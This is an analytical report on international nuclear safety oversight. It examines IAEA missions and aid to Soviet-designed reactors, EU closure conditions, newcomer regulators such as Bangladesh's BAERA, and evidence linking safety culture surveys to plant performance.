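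In 1990, after political change in Eastern Europe, governments running VVER-440/230 reactors asked the IAEA to assess them. Niehaus and Lederman report that experts from 21 countries examined ten reactors over 15 months: four at Kozloduy in Bulgaria, two at Bohunice in Czechoslovakia, and two each at Kola and Novovoronezh in Russia. The IAEA grouped about 1,300 findings into some 100 issues. According to the IAEA Bulletin, nearly 60 percent of these were highly relevant to safety and needed immediate attention.

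A 1990 mission to Kozloduy found that 217 workers had received excessive radiation doses over the plant's lifetime, according to INSP's *Kozloduy Operating History*, a record kept by a US programme that assisted Soviet-designed plants. In June 1991 a second team found serious deficiencies at all four VVER-440 units. IAEA's *The extrabudgetary project on the safety of WWER-440/230 plants* (1991) lists safety equipment in poor condition, badly trained operators, inadequate emergency procedures, serious fire hazards and a general lack of safety culture. The IAEA concluded that it would be "imprudent to continue operating the four units".

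Bulgaria accepted the findings but would not shut all four reactors at once, because they produced about a quarter of its electricity. It agreed to shut units 1 and 2 for repairs once units 3 and 4 were running again. On 9 July the IAEA's Director General called a meeting of Bulgaria, seven other governments, the European Commission, the World Bank and WANO. The Commission then agreed to pay for an action plan. According to the IAEA, the plan responded to the team's conclusions and built on a WANO proposal. It included urgent repairs, help from the French plant at Bugey and a stronger Bulgarian regulator.

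Other records support this account. That July the European Communities set aside 11.5 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for emergency aid to Kozloduy. INSP records that unit 4 restarted in August and unit 3 in November, while Bulgaria shut unit 1 in September and unit 2 in November for safety work. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, shows that by December WANO was managing the urgent "housekeeping" measures.

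The mission did not cause everything that happened that year. The IAEA noted that units 3 and 4 were already in scheduled shutdowns when Bulgaria replied to the findings. The plant had also planned to anneal a reactor vessel that autumn, heating the steel to reverse radiation damage. At least one of the later shutdowns may therefore have happened anyway. But the aid package followed the mission within weeks and addressed the problems the mission had found, so the mission very probably influenced the aid's timing and content.

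An ordinary mission may not have the same effect. OSART teams do not judge a plant's overall safety, whereas here the IAEA openly advised against running the reactors. Foreign governments were also ready to pay for repairs. All this happened five years before the Convention came into force, so it is evidence in favour of expert missions but not of the treaty.

### What money did

The $1.9 billion in foreign aid paid for training, equipment and safety assessments, and helped strengthen regulators. Experts from 32 countries and international organisations reviewed the results in June 1999. According to GAO, they found that safety had improved, most in Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia and least in Russia. American experts cautioned that the reduction in risk was hard to quantify.

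Much of this work required money as well as advice. It didn't take an international team to identify wooden fire doors as a hazard, but someone had to pay to replace them. In 2000, GAO still listed replacing these doors at Soviet-designed plants as an urgent need that the US Department of Energy had not adequately addressed. The department replied that it would provide more money for fire doors in Ukraine.

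The aid did not close the most dangerous reactors, although this was one of its main goals. GAO counted 25 reactors of the oldest designs in operation in both 1994 and 2000. Ukraine had shut one reactor at Chernobyl in 1996, but Armenia had restarted one. The G-7 group of industrialised countries adopted an aid plan in 1992 that set no closure dates and did not make assistance conditional on closure.

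Aid may even have helped keep the reactors open. The IAEA Bulletin explained in 1992 that some permanent improvements were so expensive and slow that they made sense only for a reactor that would run for many more years. A donor who pays for such work therefore gives the owner a reason to keep running the reactor. Several experts told GAO that this had happened. In May 1999, Russia's economy minister said that foreign assistance was helping the country modernise its reactors, including those that donors wanted closed.

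Some donors attached conditions to their aid. In January 1993 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) agreed to give Kozloduy 24 million ECU on condition that units 1 to 4 close as early as possible. Bulgaria expected to shut the first two by about 1997 and the others by about 1998, once it had upgraded its two newer reactors and built other sources of energy. It did not have the replacement energy in time, and all four reactors were still running in 2000.

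### What EU membership did

To join the EU, Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had to agree to close their highest-risk reactors. This condition was much harder to avoid, and it worked. Bulgaria shut Kozloduy's units 1 and 2 on 31 December 2002, Nuclear Engineering International reported, and had closed units 3 and 4 by 2007.

By then the technical advice had become much more favourable. After an earlier IAEA mission praised the plant's progress, its deputy manager for safety told Nuclear Engineering International that the experts had acknowledged the four older units could run safely. He hoped this would change attitudes in Western Europe. In June 2002 another team examined units 3 and 4, and IAEA (2002) reported that their safety now matched that of improved plants of similar age. Kozloduy's management expected its safety spending from 1991 to 2006 to exceed 700 million euros. If Bulgaria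 had followed the IAEA's verdicts, it would have closed the reactors in 1991 and kept units 3 and 4 open after 2002.

The table shows what happened to the 25 highest-risk reactors that GAO counted in 2000. Every country in the table had received both IAEA missions and foreign aid.

| Country | Highest-risk reactors in 2000 | Outside pressure to close them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 4 VVER-440/230 | EBRD grant and EU membership | All closed by 2007 |
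| Lithuania | 2 RBMK | EBRD grant and EU membership | All closed by 2010 |
| Slovakia | 2 VVER-440/230 | EU membership | All closed by 2010 |
| Ukraine | 1 RBMK | EBRD grant and an agreement to close Chernobyl | Closed in December 2000 |
| Armenia | 1 VVER-440/230 | No EU membership condition | Still running in 2010 |
| Russia | 11 RBMK, 4 VVER-440/230 | EBRD grant required new licensing procedures, not closure | All 11 RBMKs still running in 2010 |

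Russia differs from the other countries in ways that could also explain its decision. It had designed the reactors, and it had hosted few missions for the size of its fleet. Bulgaria's history is more convincing evidence, because the country and the reactors stayed the same while the incentives changed. Bulgaria received blunt advice and money in 1991 and a grant with a loose condition in 1993, but it closed no reactor permanently until its EU membership depended on it.

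Russia has since retired some of its RBMKs. Leningrad 1 closed in 2018 and Leningrad 2 in 2020, and NucNet counted seven still operating in January 2026, all in Russia. The World Nuclear Association expects the remaining units to close by the mid-2030s (*Russia*, 2026). World Nuclear News' *Leningrad 4 given five-year life extension licence* reports that Russia's regulator has allowed one of them to reach 50 years of operation. The state nuclear company, Rosatom, is building two new reactors at the same site to replace Leningrad 3 and 4, so closure dates seem to depend on the reactors' age and the supply of new capacity.

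Closures are easy to count, but they may not account for most of the safety gain. Suppose one Kozloduy reactor had a core damage risk of 1,000 in a million per year in 1991, and upgrades had cut this to 200 by 2002. Closing it would then remove the remaining 200. In this invented case, advice and money would have removed four times as much annual risk as the EU's closure condition. In practice the two effects are harder to separate, since the plant's managers may have upgraded partly in the hope of avoiding closure.

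### Following the results of the 2026 review meeting

The Convention's review process ought to make changes easier to trace, because each country should explain in its national report what it has done about earlier Challenges and Suggestions. In April 2026, the country groups issued 164 Challenges and 57 Suggestions, a total of 221 requests for action. They also recognised 22 "Good Practices" and 207 "Areas of Good Performance", so they issued slightly more praise (229 items) than requests.

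These totals are a poor measure of safety, partly because a country could receive fewer Challenges if its group was more lenient. The Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety acknowledged that the groups had used different methods and reached different results, despite new checklists meant to make their praise more consistent. The summary report also gives no figure for how many earlier Challenges parties had dealt with. The president of the previous meeting had asked for progress on eight common issues. The 2026 summary states that parties with nuclear plants "addressed" these issues in their reports, but it lists no results.

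An outsider can still follow some countries. NRC's *United States of America National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* collects the American reports for successive review meetings. The latest, the tenth, is dated May 2026. An analyst could take each Challenge, record what the country promises in its next report, and look for a regulation, budget or inspection record that confirms it. The national report isn't enough by itself, because the country writes it and the group's discussion of it is confidential.

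France's results show how difficult the last step can be. The French regulator received more than 240 questions before the meeting, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The meeting identified two key issues for France: handling several applications to build reactors at the same time, and reaching a position on whether existing reactors can run for more than 60 years. Anyone can check whether the regulator has published a position on ageing reactors, but judging how well it has handled the applications would require figures on staff, delays and the quality of its reviews. Progress by the next meeting would be weak evidence of the Convention's influence, because the regulator would have to deal with both issues anyway under France's plans for new and old reactors.

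The parties have asked the meeting's officers to survey them on how well the Convention's processes work, with a focus on recent changes. Another set of general ratings would have the same weaknesses as the 2009 survey. The officers could instead ask each party to name one earlier Challenge it has resolved, give the date of the decision, and cite a public document that explains why it acted. Other parties could then check the answers before they meet again in April 2029.

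## Checking whether newcomer states' regulators work in practice

China and Pakistan already had nuclear power plants when they joined the Convention, so it is hard to separate the treaty's influence on their regulators from what was there before. International influence is easier to identify in a newcomer state, one that is building or planning its first plant, because nobody there has ever licensed a power reactor. If the country's nuclear law, staffing plan and licensing steps match the IAEA's documents, an older system cannot explain the match. The advice also arrives before the regulator has formed habits.

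Newcomer states already regulate medical and industrial radiation sources, and some have research reactors. They also take advice from the reactor's supplier and from foreign governments. Even so, if international guidance has a large effect on regulators anywhere, it should have one in these states.

### The Milestones approach and its reviews

The IAEA first published its guide for newcomers in 2007. The current edition, *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (IAEA 2024), divides the work into three phases. In phase 1 the government studies nuclear power until it can make "a knowledgeable commitment". In phase 2 it sets up the laws and organisations it needs before inviting bids or negotiating a contract. Phase 3 ends when the country is ready to operate its first plant. In each phase the country works through 19 "infrastructure issues", which include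 nuclear safety, the legal framework, the regulator, staffing, funding, the electricity grid, emergency planning and waste. The guide is not one of the IAEA's safety standards. Member states can comment on drafts, but the text does not need their consensus.

A government can ask the IAEA to check its progress through an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR). The IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2021) describes the steps. The government sends a letter naming the phase it wants reviewed. Eight to twelve months before the mission, it evaluates itself on all 19 issues and says whether each needs significant, minor or no further action. IAEA staff check the evidence, and a preparatory visit settles the agenda. A team of 8 to 11 IAEA staff and outside experts then interviews officials and writes recommendations and suggestions. The country turns these into an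 action plan, and a follow-up team should return 18 to 30 months after the mission.

The conditions for the regulator become stricter with each phase. At the end of phase 1, the country needs only a plan for its regulatory framework. By the end of phase 2, it should have a competent and effectively independent regulator. Phase 3 reviews take place just before the operator loads fuel.

The IAEA also helps countries carry out their action plans, typically with a team of 15 to 20 of its own staff for each country. This is useful, but the agency later assesses work it helped to do. In phase 3 reviews, the IAEA also fills in part of the country's self-evaluation with information from its other missions, so a good result is not fully independent of those earlier reviews.

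By April 2020 the agency had carried out 30 INIR missions in 21 countries. Of these, 23 were reviews of phases 1 and 2, five were follow-ups and two were trials of the phase 3 review. Eighteen of the 23 reviews had taken place by the end of 2017, but only five of those (28 percent) had received a follow-up by April 2020, even though requesting a mission is supposed to commit a country to a follow-up. The figure for OSART was about 69 percent. Bangladesh's follow-up came five years after its first mission, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Belarus and Türkiye had none. When teams returned, some countries had completed the work, while others had acted on only part of the advice, mostly because political decisions had been delayed.

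### A law is not yet a regulator

When the IAEA asked for evidence that a regulator was ready, some governments cited the law that created it. The agency replied that a law cannot prepare a regulator to oversee a nuclear programme, and asked for practical steps such as recruitment, training and new regulations. Some of those steps can also exist mainly on paper, so the table suggests what an investigator could look for.

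| Question | Adoption on paper | Working capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Is the regulator independent? | A law separates it from the operator and from promotion of nuclear power | Its head keeps the job after an unwelcome decision |
| Does it have staff and money? | The government approves a staffing plan and a budget | Trained people fill the posts, and the money arrives on time |
| Does it rely on the vendor's country? | It adopts the vendor country's technical codes | Its own staff can find errors in the vendor's safety analysis |
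| Can it decide against the operator? | It has an enforcement policy | It has refused, delayed or attached costly conditions to a licence |

INIR teams found much more in the middle column than in the last. In phase 2 reviews, they found that many countries still had to secure their regulator's independence and give it the resources and skills to assess a licence application and inspect construction. The teams called for more work on staffing in every phase 2 review. In several countries, the construction project was advancing faster than the institutions around it.

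The IAEA warns that this gap can cause delays and extra costs. The gap can also affect safety. If a licence application arrives before the regulator has enough qualified staff, the regulator must either delay the project or approve something it cannot properly check.

Nigeria shows that these weaknesses can persist in an established agency. It has operated a research reactor since 2004 and once planned up to 4,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2025, but it has not started building a power plant. World Nuclear News' *Nigerian regulator committed to safety, says IAEA* describes an IRRS mission that praised the regulator's commitment but doubted its independence. The team recommended that the government separate it from bodies whose interests could influence its decisions. It also suggested that the regulator identify the skills it lacked, make sure every facility had a valid authorisation,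 and adopt an enforcement policy. The advice on authorisations implies that the regulator was not fully using its legal powers.

### Five newcomers compared

All five countries in the next table hosted INIR missions. Four of them bought Russian reactors.

| Country | INIR missions to April 2020 | Regulator's position | Builder and main source of money | First plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Phase 2 (2011), phase 3 (2018) | Separate federal authority | South Korean; Abu Dhabi government | All four units in commercial operation |
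| Belarus | Phases 1 and 2 (2012), phase 3 (2020) | Department of the emergencies ministry | Russian; Russian state loan | Operating |
| Bangladesh | Phases 1 and 2 (2011), follow-up (2016) | Separate authority, under the same ministry as the operator | Russian; Russian state loan | First unit joined the grid in November 2026 |
| Türkiye | Phase 2 (2013) | Separate agency since 2018 | Russian; Rosatom owns the plant | Under construction in April 2026 |
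| Egypt | Phase 2 (2019) | Separate authority | Russian; Russian state loan | Under construction in April 2026 |

The **UAE** has the strongest record. It joined the Convention in 2009 and invited a review of its regulator, FANR, in 2011, years before its first reactor started (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)*, 2013). According to the UAE's own report to the 2026 review meeting, summarised in Rasheed's *UAE showcases nuclear safety progress at international review meeting*, FANR had tightened its rules on physical protection and cybersecurity and strengthened the certification of plant operators. New rules again belong in the middle column.

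The licensing of the first unit at the Barakah plant is more informative. FANR received the application in 2015 and granted the licence in February 2020, about three years after the owner had planned to start the reactor. A regulator that only wanted to please its government would have had good reason to move faster. But the operator also needed more time to prepare its staff, so not all of the delay was due to FANR.

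In **Belarus**, the regulator is a department of the Ministry for Emergency Situations, according to the IAEA. This separates it from the energy ministry, which is responsible for the plant, but its head still works under a minister. The best evidence that Belarus can stand up to its supplier, Rosatom, is from 2016. After a contractor mishandled the first unit's reactor vessel during installation, Belarus insisted on a different one, and Rosatom agreed. But the energy ministry led the public dispute, so this is weak evidence of the regulator's own strength. Unlike the UAE, Belarus was among the few parties whose national reports were already public at the time of the 2026 review meeting.

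**Türkiye** separated regulation from promotion late. Its atomic energy authority, which did both, licensed construction of the first unit at Akkuyu in April 2018, and the government created a new regulator only that July. Under the Milestones approach, an independent regulator should exist before the country negotiates a contract. Türkiye signed its agreement with Russia in 2010, and an INIR team reviewed its phase 2 preparations in 2013. The new regulator oversees a plant that belongs to Rosatom, a Russian state company. Turkish officials may find it easier to be strict because their own government doesn't own the plant, but Rosatom has most of the expertise on the reactor.

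The IAEA expects newcomers to join the relevant treaties by the end of phase 2, before construction starts. Egypt joined the Convention only after the 2023 review meeting, when it was already building its first nuclear power plant.

### Bangladesh's regulator in its first real test

The most recent evidence comes from Bangladesh. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Bangladesh* (2022) records a visit by 15 regulators from ten countries. None came from Russia, and one came from Egypt, whose regulator would soon face similar decisions. The team found strong political support for the Bangladeshi regulator, BAERA, reported that the government had approved its budgets in full, and praised its use of expert committees. But the team also said that the government needed to protect BAERA's independence in making decisions, and that the country still lacked a comprehensive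 national policy for safety. Outside technical organisations were helping with assessment and inspection, and the team discussed with BAERA how far to use the vendor country's codes and standards.

Three years later, an outside critic described some of the same problems. In *What must change before Rooppur nuclear plant goes live*, Islam, a professor of nuclear engineering in Dhaka, pointed out that the regulator, the plant's operator and the state atomic energy commission all came under the Ministry of Science and Technology. He wrote that most of the regulations needed to operate the plant did not yet exist, and warned that without its own technical support organisation, the country would depend on Russian or Indian help. His article is an opinion piece, but readers can check the ministry's role and count the published regulations.

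Bangladesh's failure to answer its written questions before the 2026 review meeting is consistent with this. It had submitted its report on time and asked other countries questions, so it was not ignoring the process. According to the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 79 questions received no reply. Most were probably meant for Bangladesh, because the other two parties that did not respond, Lebanon and Tunisia, had submitted no report to question. The answers were due in March, when Bangladesh was preparing to start its first reactor, and a regulator with too few experts might sensibly have put the reactor first. If so, the missing answers are better explained by a shortage of staff, which is still a safety concern, than by secrecy.

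BAERA's decisions on the Rooppur plant later that year show a working procedure. The regulator began its final inspection in July (The Daily Star, *Rooppur nuclear plant set for 'criticality' stage ahead of power generation*, 2026). The reactor reached its first self-sustaining chain reaction on 11 October, three days after BAERA gave permission (World Nuclear News, *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 achieves criticality*, 2026). BAERA's chairman told the newspaper Manab Zamin (2026) that the plant would need two more approvals before it could join the grid. On 24 October, the operator was waiting for clearance to raise power (bdnews24.com, *Rooppur's first unit passes physics test, power start-up awaits clearance*, 2026), and it had received clearance by 29 October (bdnews24.com, *Rooppur's first unit cleared to begin power startup*, 2026). The unit supplied its first electricity on 17 November (World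 Nuclear News, *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy*, 2026).

Three approvals in six weeks do not show whether BAERA could have refused. Suppose a capable regulator sends back one application in five, while a compliant one approves everything. The capable regulator would approve three in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The questions BAERA asked the operator, and any changes it demanded before each approval, would be much better evidence.

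On 19 November, bdnews24.com's Bengali service (2026) reported that the IAEA had made five recommendations on how Bangladesh should prepare for a nuclear emergency at Rooppur, where the reactor had first started more than five weeks earlier. Islam had argued that the country needed a fully working emergency centre before the plant began operating. If any of the recommendations concerned something essential, BAERA should have insisted on it before permitting the reactor to start.

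### Hired experts, vendors and lenders

The IAEA was never the only source of help. Belarus had IAEA projects, technical assistance from the European Commission, and cooperation agreements with 17 countries. The head of its regulator said the challenge was to make all of these work together. With several sources of help, an analyst cannot assume that the IAEA was responsible for any particular improvement.

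In the UAE, foreign specialists are a strong rival explanation for how well the regulator, FANR, works. Its first director general, William Travers, had been the top staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and its current head, Christer Viktorsson, also came from abroad. Experienced regulators bring habits of questioning an operator that a country cannot get from a template. Checking whether FANR's questions get easier as Emirati staff replace the foreigners would be more useful than comparing its rules with IAEA standards. That comparison would not separate the specialists' influence from the IAEA's, because experts from established regulators help write the standards.

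Vendors can influence both the plant and its regulator. The IAEA's review of INIR missions notes that agreements between governments may cover loans, fuel, experienced staff for the operator, and support for the regulator. When all of these come from one country, the people who teach the regulator how to judge the reactor have an interest in its approval. But that country's help can also make the plant safer, since its regulator may already have found faults in similar reactors.

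Export conditions and lenders probably explain less about how a regulator behaves day to day. The United States, for instance, attached conditions to nuclear trade with the UAE mainly to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. A lender wants a credible regulator because an accident or a long shutdown would put repayment at risk, but it also wants the plant to start earning money soon. Loan agreements could show whether the borrower had to meet any safety conditions before receiving the money.

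All five countries used the Milestones approach, so it may help explain features they share, such as a regulator with its own legal powers. It cannot by itself explain why FANR seems stronger than BAERA. Money, foreign staff and the choice of supplier are more likely reasons, though the same advice may also work better in a country that can afford to follow it.

### What six operating reactors can show

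The UAE's four reactors and Belarus's two had completed only about 25 reactor-years of commercial operation by late 2026. Even if their accident rate were one per 500 reactor-years, ten times the rate in the earlier example, the chance of no accident so far would be 95 percent. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence about the risk of severe accidents.

Scram counts could already reveal a large problem. At the American rate of 0.73 scrams per reactor-year, the six reactors would have had about 18, and at twice that rate about 36. An analyst could tell these totals apart, but would have to compare the six with other new reactors, because reactors often scram more in their early years while staff correct faults.

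Better evidence may come sooner for Bangladesh. Under the IAEA's usual timetable, a follow-up to the 2022 review of BAERA is due by the end of 2026. The follow-up team could check whether BAERA is still under the same ministry as the operator, and how many of the missing operating regulations are now in force.

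## Measuring whether the idea of safety culture changed safety

Staffing and licensing steps are easier to check than working habits, such as whether an engineer who notices a fault reports it. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's advisers called these habits "safety culture". Regulators and operators in many countries adopted the idea, though they were not required to.

### How the idea spread

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the IAEA's Director General, introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986 in INSAG-1, its first report on Chernobyl. The panel relied on an account by Soviet experts that blamed the accident almost entirely on the plant's operators. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Western nuclear professionals, who also needed to reassure the public, endorsed this emphasis on human error.

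Five years later, the IAEA published a definition in INSAG-4, *Safety Culture* (1991). Under this definition, an organisation has a safety culture if its characteristics and its people's attitudes ensure that safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The definition has two components: a framework that managers are responsible for, and the way staff at all levels respond to it. INSAG expected everyone in the industry to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added a list of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

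INSAG-7, *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), revised INSAG's view of the accident. Some of the operators' supposed violations, such as running the reactor continuously at very low power, had broken no rule. The control rods were also badly designed, because inserting them to shut the reactor down could briefly raise the power at the bottom of the core. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered this in 1983. The responsible engineering organisation told every plant with this type of reactor that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did. INSAG still considered the operators' critical actions ill judged, but it now found a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors.

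National regulators and the industry took up the idea in stages. The NRC, the American regulator, issued the first of two policy statements in 1989 and has included safety culture in its routine oversight since 2006, according to its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. The IAEA was offering missions to assess safety culture by the mid-1990s, and INPO published its own principles in 2004. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) records that the IAEA put almost the same definition into its safety requirements in 2016, but widened it from nuclear plants to radiation protection and safety in general.

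### Davis-Besse: good indicators and a corroded reactor

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked tube and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's water, a job it was not designed to do. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the core would probably have melted if the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed.

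The plant's ratings did not indicate a problem. From April 2000, when the NRC began grading plants by colour, Davis-Besse received only green, the best of four grades. The NRC had already considered it a good performer for years, and therefore gave it less attention.

One of the indicators stayed green as long as unidentified leakage was below half a gallon per minute, and Davis-Besse never exceeded that limit under the new system. But NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* cites tests showing that leaks too small for the plant's instruments to measure could corrode steel at about four inches a year. At that rate, acid would get through the 6.63-inch lid in about 20 months, which is less than the two and a half years that NRC inspectors left between two reviews of how the plant corrected its problems. The actual corrosion probably took several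 years.

Another sign was that filters in the plant's radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, were clogging so often by May 1999 that staff planned to change each one every other day. Laboratory tests that November found rust in the filters. The owner, FirstEnergy, let its restart schedule limit how much acid the staff could clean off the lid. For more than a decade, mainly because of the cost, it had also put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

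Operators at Bugey in France had found cracks in the same kind of tube in 1991, and France responded with extensive inspections and began replacing lids. The NRC and American companies knew about the French cracks but concluded that they were not an immediate safety concern. In this case, the international exchange of experience provided the information but did not change American practice enough.

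The NRC later identified many failings in the plant's safety culture, but its investigators already knew about the hole when they looked for them. To use such failings as a warning, a regulator would need to know how often they appear at sound plants. Suppose 2 percent of plants have a serious hidden fault, and managers postpone awkward repairs at 90 percent of those plants and 30 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 plants, managers would postpone repairs at 18 with a fault and 294 without one, so only about 6 percent of the plants with postponed repairs would have a fault. Postponed repairs may justify an extra inspection, but they do not show that a plant is unsafe.

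### Measuring culture directly

The NRC's indicators did not directly assess safety culture, so the panel overseeing the restart asked FirstEnergy to have the plant's culture evaluated. According to Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003), a team of consultants read company documents, surveyed staff, conducted 88 interviews of about an hour each, asked the interviewees to fill in rating scales, and used checklists while watching people work.

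The team used several methods because a safety culture is easier to claim than to observe. It followed organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's model, which separates an organisation's visible signs, such as policy statements, from the values it claims and the assumptions its people work by. FirstEnergy had written new safety policies and provided money for the restart. But almost a year after workers discovered the hole, the team concluded that the five characteristics of a good safety culture were "not yet clearly evident" at the plant.

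Each method has gaps. A survey reaches many people cheaply, but it records their perceptions, and those with something to hide may not reply. An interviewer can ask for examples, but only from people who attend. At Davis-Besse, the team could not interview eight of the people it wanted to, and six of them worked in operations, the department that runs the reactor. Observers see actual work, though people may be more careful when watched. Outside assessors have less reason than managers to overrate the plant, but they see it for only a few weeks.

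### What the largest American study found

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared survey results with plant records at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 percent of the total. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen workers at each site to take the survey, and 48 percent replied, which gave 2,876 usable responses.

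Workers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the answers to 60 statements at each site and correlated these averages with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and 2011. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse one. A negative figure here means that sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

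| Measure of performance | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings about how the plant identifies and fixes problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| All inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Inspection findings linked to human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
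| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Safety concerns that staff reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Recurring weaknesses that the NRC considered unresolved | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Only the first three measures were significantly related to survey scores in both years. Three others were significantly related only in the same year, and four only in the next. Thirteen of the 22 correlations were significant, compared with about one expected by chance, so the survey scores were related to at least some of the measures.

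The relationships are modest, however. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For scrams, that share is 14 percent in the same year and 7 percent in the next. With only 63 sites, the 95 percent confidence interval for the next-year correlation runs from −0.02 to −0.49, or from almost no shared variation to about 24 percent.

Morrow and colleagues also split the survey into nine themes, such as training and management commitment, and found that together they accounted for 23 to 52 percent of the variation in most of the same-year measures. These figures overstate the survey's explanatory power, because nine sets of random numbers would account for about 15 percent of the variation among 63 sites. The standard adjustment for this lowers the range to 10 to 43 percent.

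The paper summarises studies in other industries, which found similar correlations between survey scores and accidents or injuries, from −0.22 to −0.39. Correlations with safe behaviour were stronger, at 0.43 to 0.61, but workers reported that behaviour themselves, and someone who wants to give a good impression will rate both the company and their own conduct highly. Studies that followed organisations over time had mixed results. One five-year study found that a good safety climate led to safer behaviour, and that safer behaviour was followed by fewer accidents, but climate scores did not predict the next year's accidents.

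A more recent peer-reviewed study examined safety culture and performance indicators in US nuclear waste cleanup. EFCOG (2023), a group of US Department of Energy contractors, published a guide to the study for specialists without research training. Cleanup sites have no power reactors to scram, so the 2010 test cannot be repeated there.

### Whether better culture causes better performance

Morrow and colleagues surveyed each site only once, in 2010, so they could not observe any site's culture improving, and they warned against drawing causal conclusions. Some readers have still taken the survey as proof of cause and effect. A conference paper by Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), for example, cites it as evidence that performance improves as safety culture improves.

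Good performance may raise survey scores. Workers answered between June and August, but the 2010 figures cover the whole year, so staff at a plant that had scrammed three times by May knew about it when they rated their managers. The training results fit this explanation. Of all the themes, training ratings had the strongest link with scrams in 2010 (−0.46), but almost none with scrams in 2011 (−0.09). If poor training had caused the scrams, the link should have lasted into 2011, because a plant cannot retrain its workforce in a few months.

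The next-year results could have the same problem, since plants that do badly one year often do badly the next. If the correlation between a plant's scrams in one year and the next were 0.5, a survey that merely reflected the 2010 scrams would have a correlation of −0.37 × 0.5, or about −0.19, with those in 2011. The actual correlation was −0.27, and 63 sites are too few to distinguish the two. The researchers did not adjust for earlier performance, which would have been the simplest way to check.

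Capable managers could also produce both results. A company that maintains its pumps and treats its staff well may have fewer scrams and happier employees, even if the employees' attitudes have no separate effect on the pumps.

People also tend to give the answers expected of them. Statements about personal responsibility, such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7, compared with 5.07 for statements about management's commitment to safety. Almost everyone agreed with the personal responsibility statements, so they were little help in judging how well a plant performed.

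The best evidence for a causal effect is that survey results were more strongly linked to lost output and staff complaints to the NRC a year after the survey than at the time. We would expect this if a weakening culture takes time to cause trouble, but differences of this size could be chance. A better test would be to survey the same plants every year and check whether changes in their scores come before changes in performance.

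### Who gets the blame

In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Silbey (2009) argues that talk of safety culture is a way of assigning responsibility for dangerous technology. People who use the term often treat culture as the attitudes of individuals, usually the workers with the least authority. This draws attention away from conflicts of interest within a company and from whether anyone should run such a hazardous system at all. INSAG-1, the report in which INSAG coined the term, fits her argument. It accepted the Soviet case against the operators and missed a major design fault because INSAG lacked information about the control rods.

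Defenders can point out that INSAG corrected this itself. INSAG-4 covers legislation and senior management before individuals, and INSAG-7 applies the term "safety culture" to designers and regulators. Silbey accepts that talk about culture need not focus on low-level workers. In the American survey, 20 of the 60 statements were about management's commitment to safety and only three were about personal responsibility.

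This answers the charge that the concept itself blames workers, but the usual measures of it still have the bias she describes. None of the survey's nine themes covers the reactor's design, the regulator or the owner's finances, so a plant with faulty control rods could score six out of seven. At Davis-Besse, a more questioning workforce might have reported the rust sooner, but only the owner could pay to modify the lid.

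### Words, programmes or behaviour

The term "safety culture" clearly spread. Silbey, in *Talking about safety and culture*, counted more than 2,250 articles that used it between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 references in the previous decade and none before 1980. Practice followed more slowly. IAEA (1998) acknowledged that the definition was widely known but that nobody had adequately summarised or publicised how to apply it.

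Safety culture programmes also spread, though some required little. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the US regulator's 2011 policy statement praised a positive safety culture without requiring plant owners to have one. Routine oversight has gone further since 2006, with inspectors looking for signs of a weak culture.

There is much less evidence that behaviour changed. Davis-Besse's lid corroded after the NRC had issued its first policy statement. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) names the lack of a strong safety culture in Japan as an important contributing factor in the accident, which happened 25 years after INSAG introduced the term.

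The best-documented attempt to change behaviour took place at Davis-Besse after 2002. The consultants took their definition of safety culture from INSAG-4 and their five characteristics from a later INSAG report, so the international advice gave them a way to describe what was wrong. But FirstEnergy also needed the NRC's approval to restart the plant. The NRC kept the reactor shut for two years, partly because of doubts about the plant's safety culture, and then required annual independent assessments for five years. In 2009, NRC officials were satisfied that the company had fixed its organisational problems.

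## Comparing government-run reviews with the industry's own

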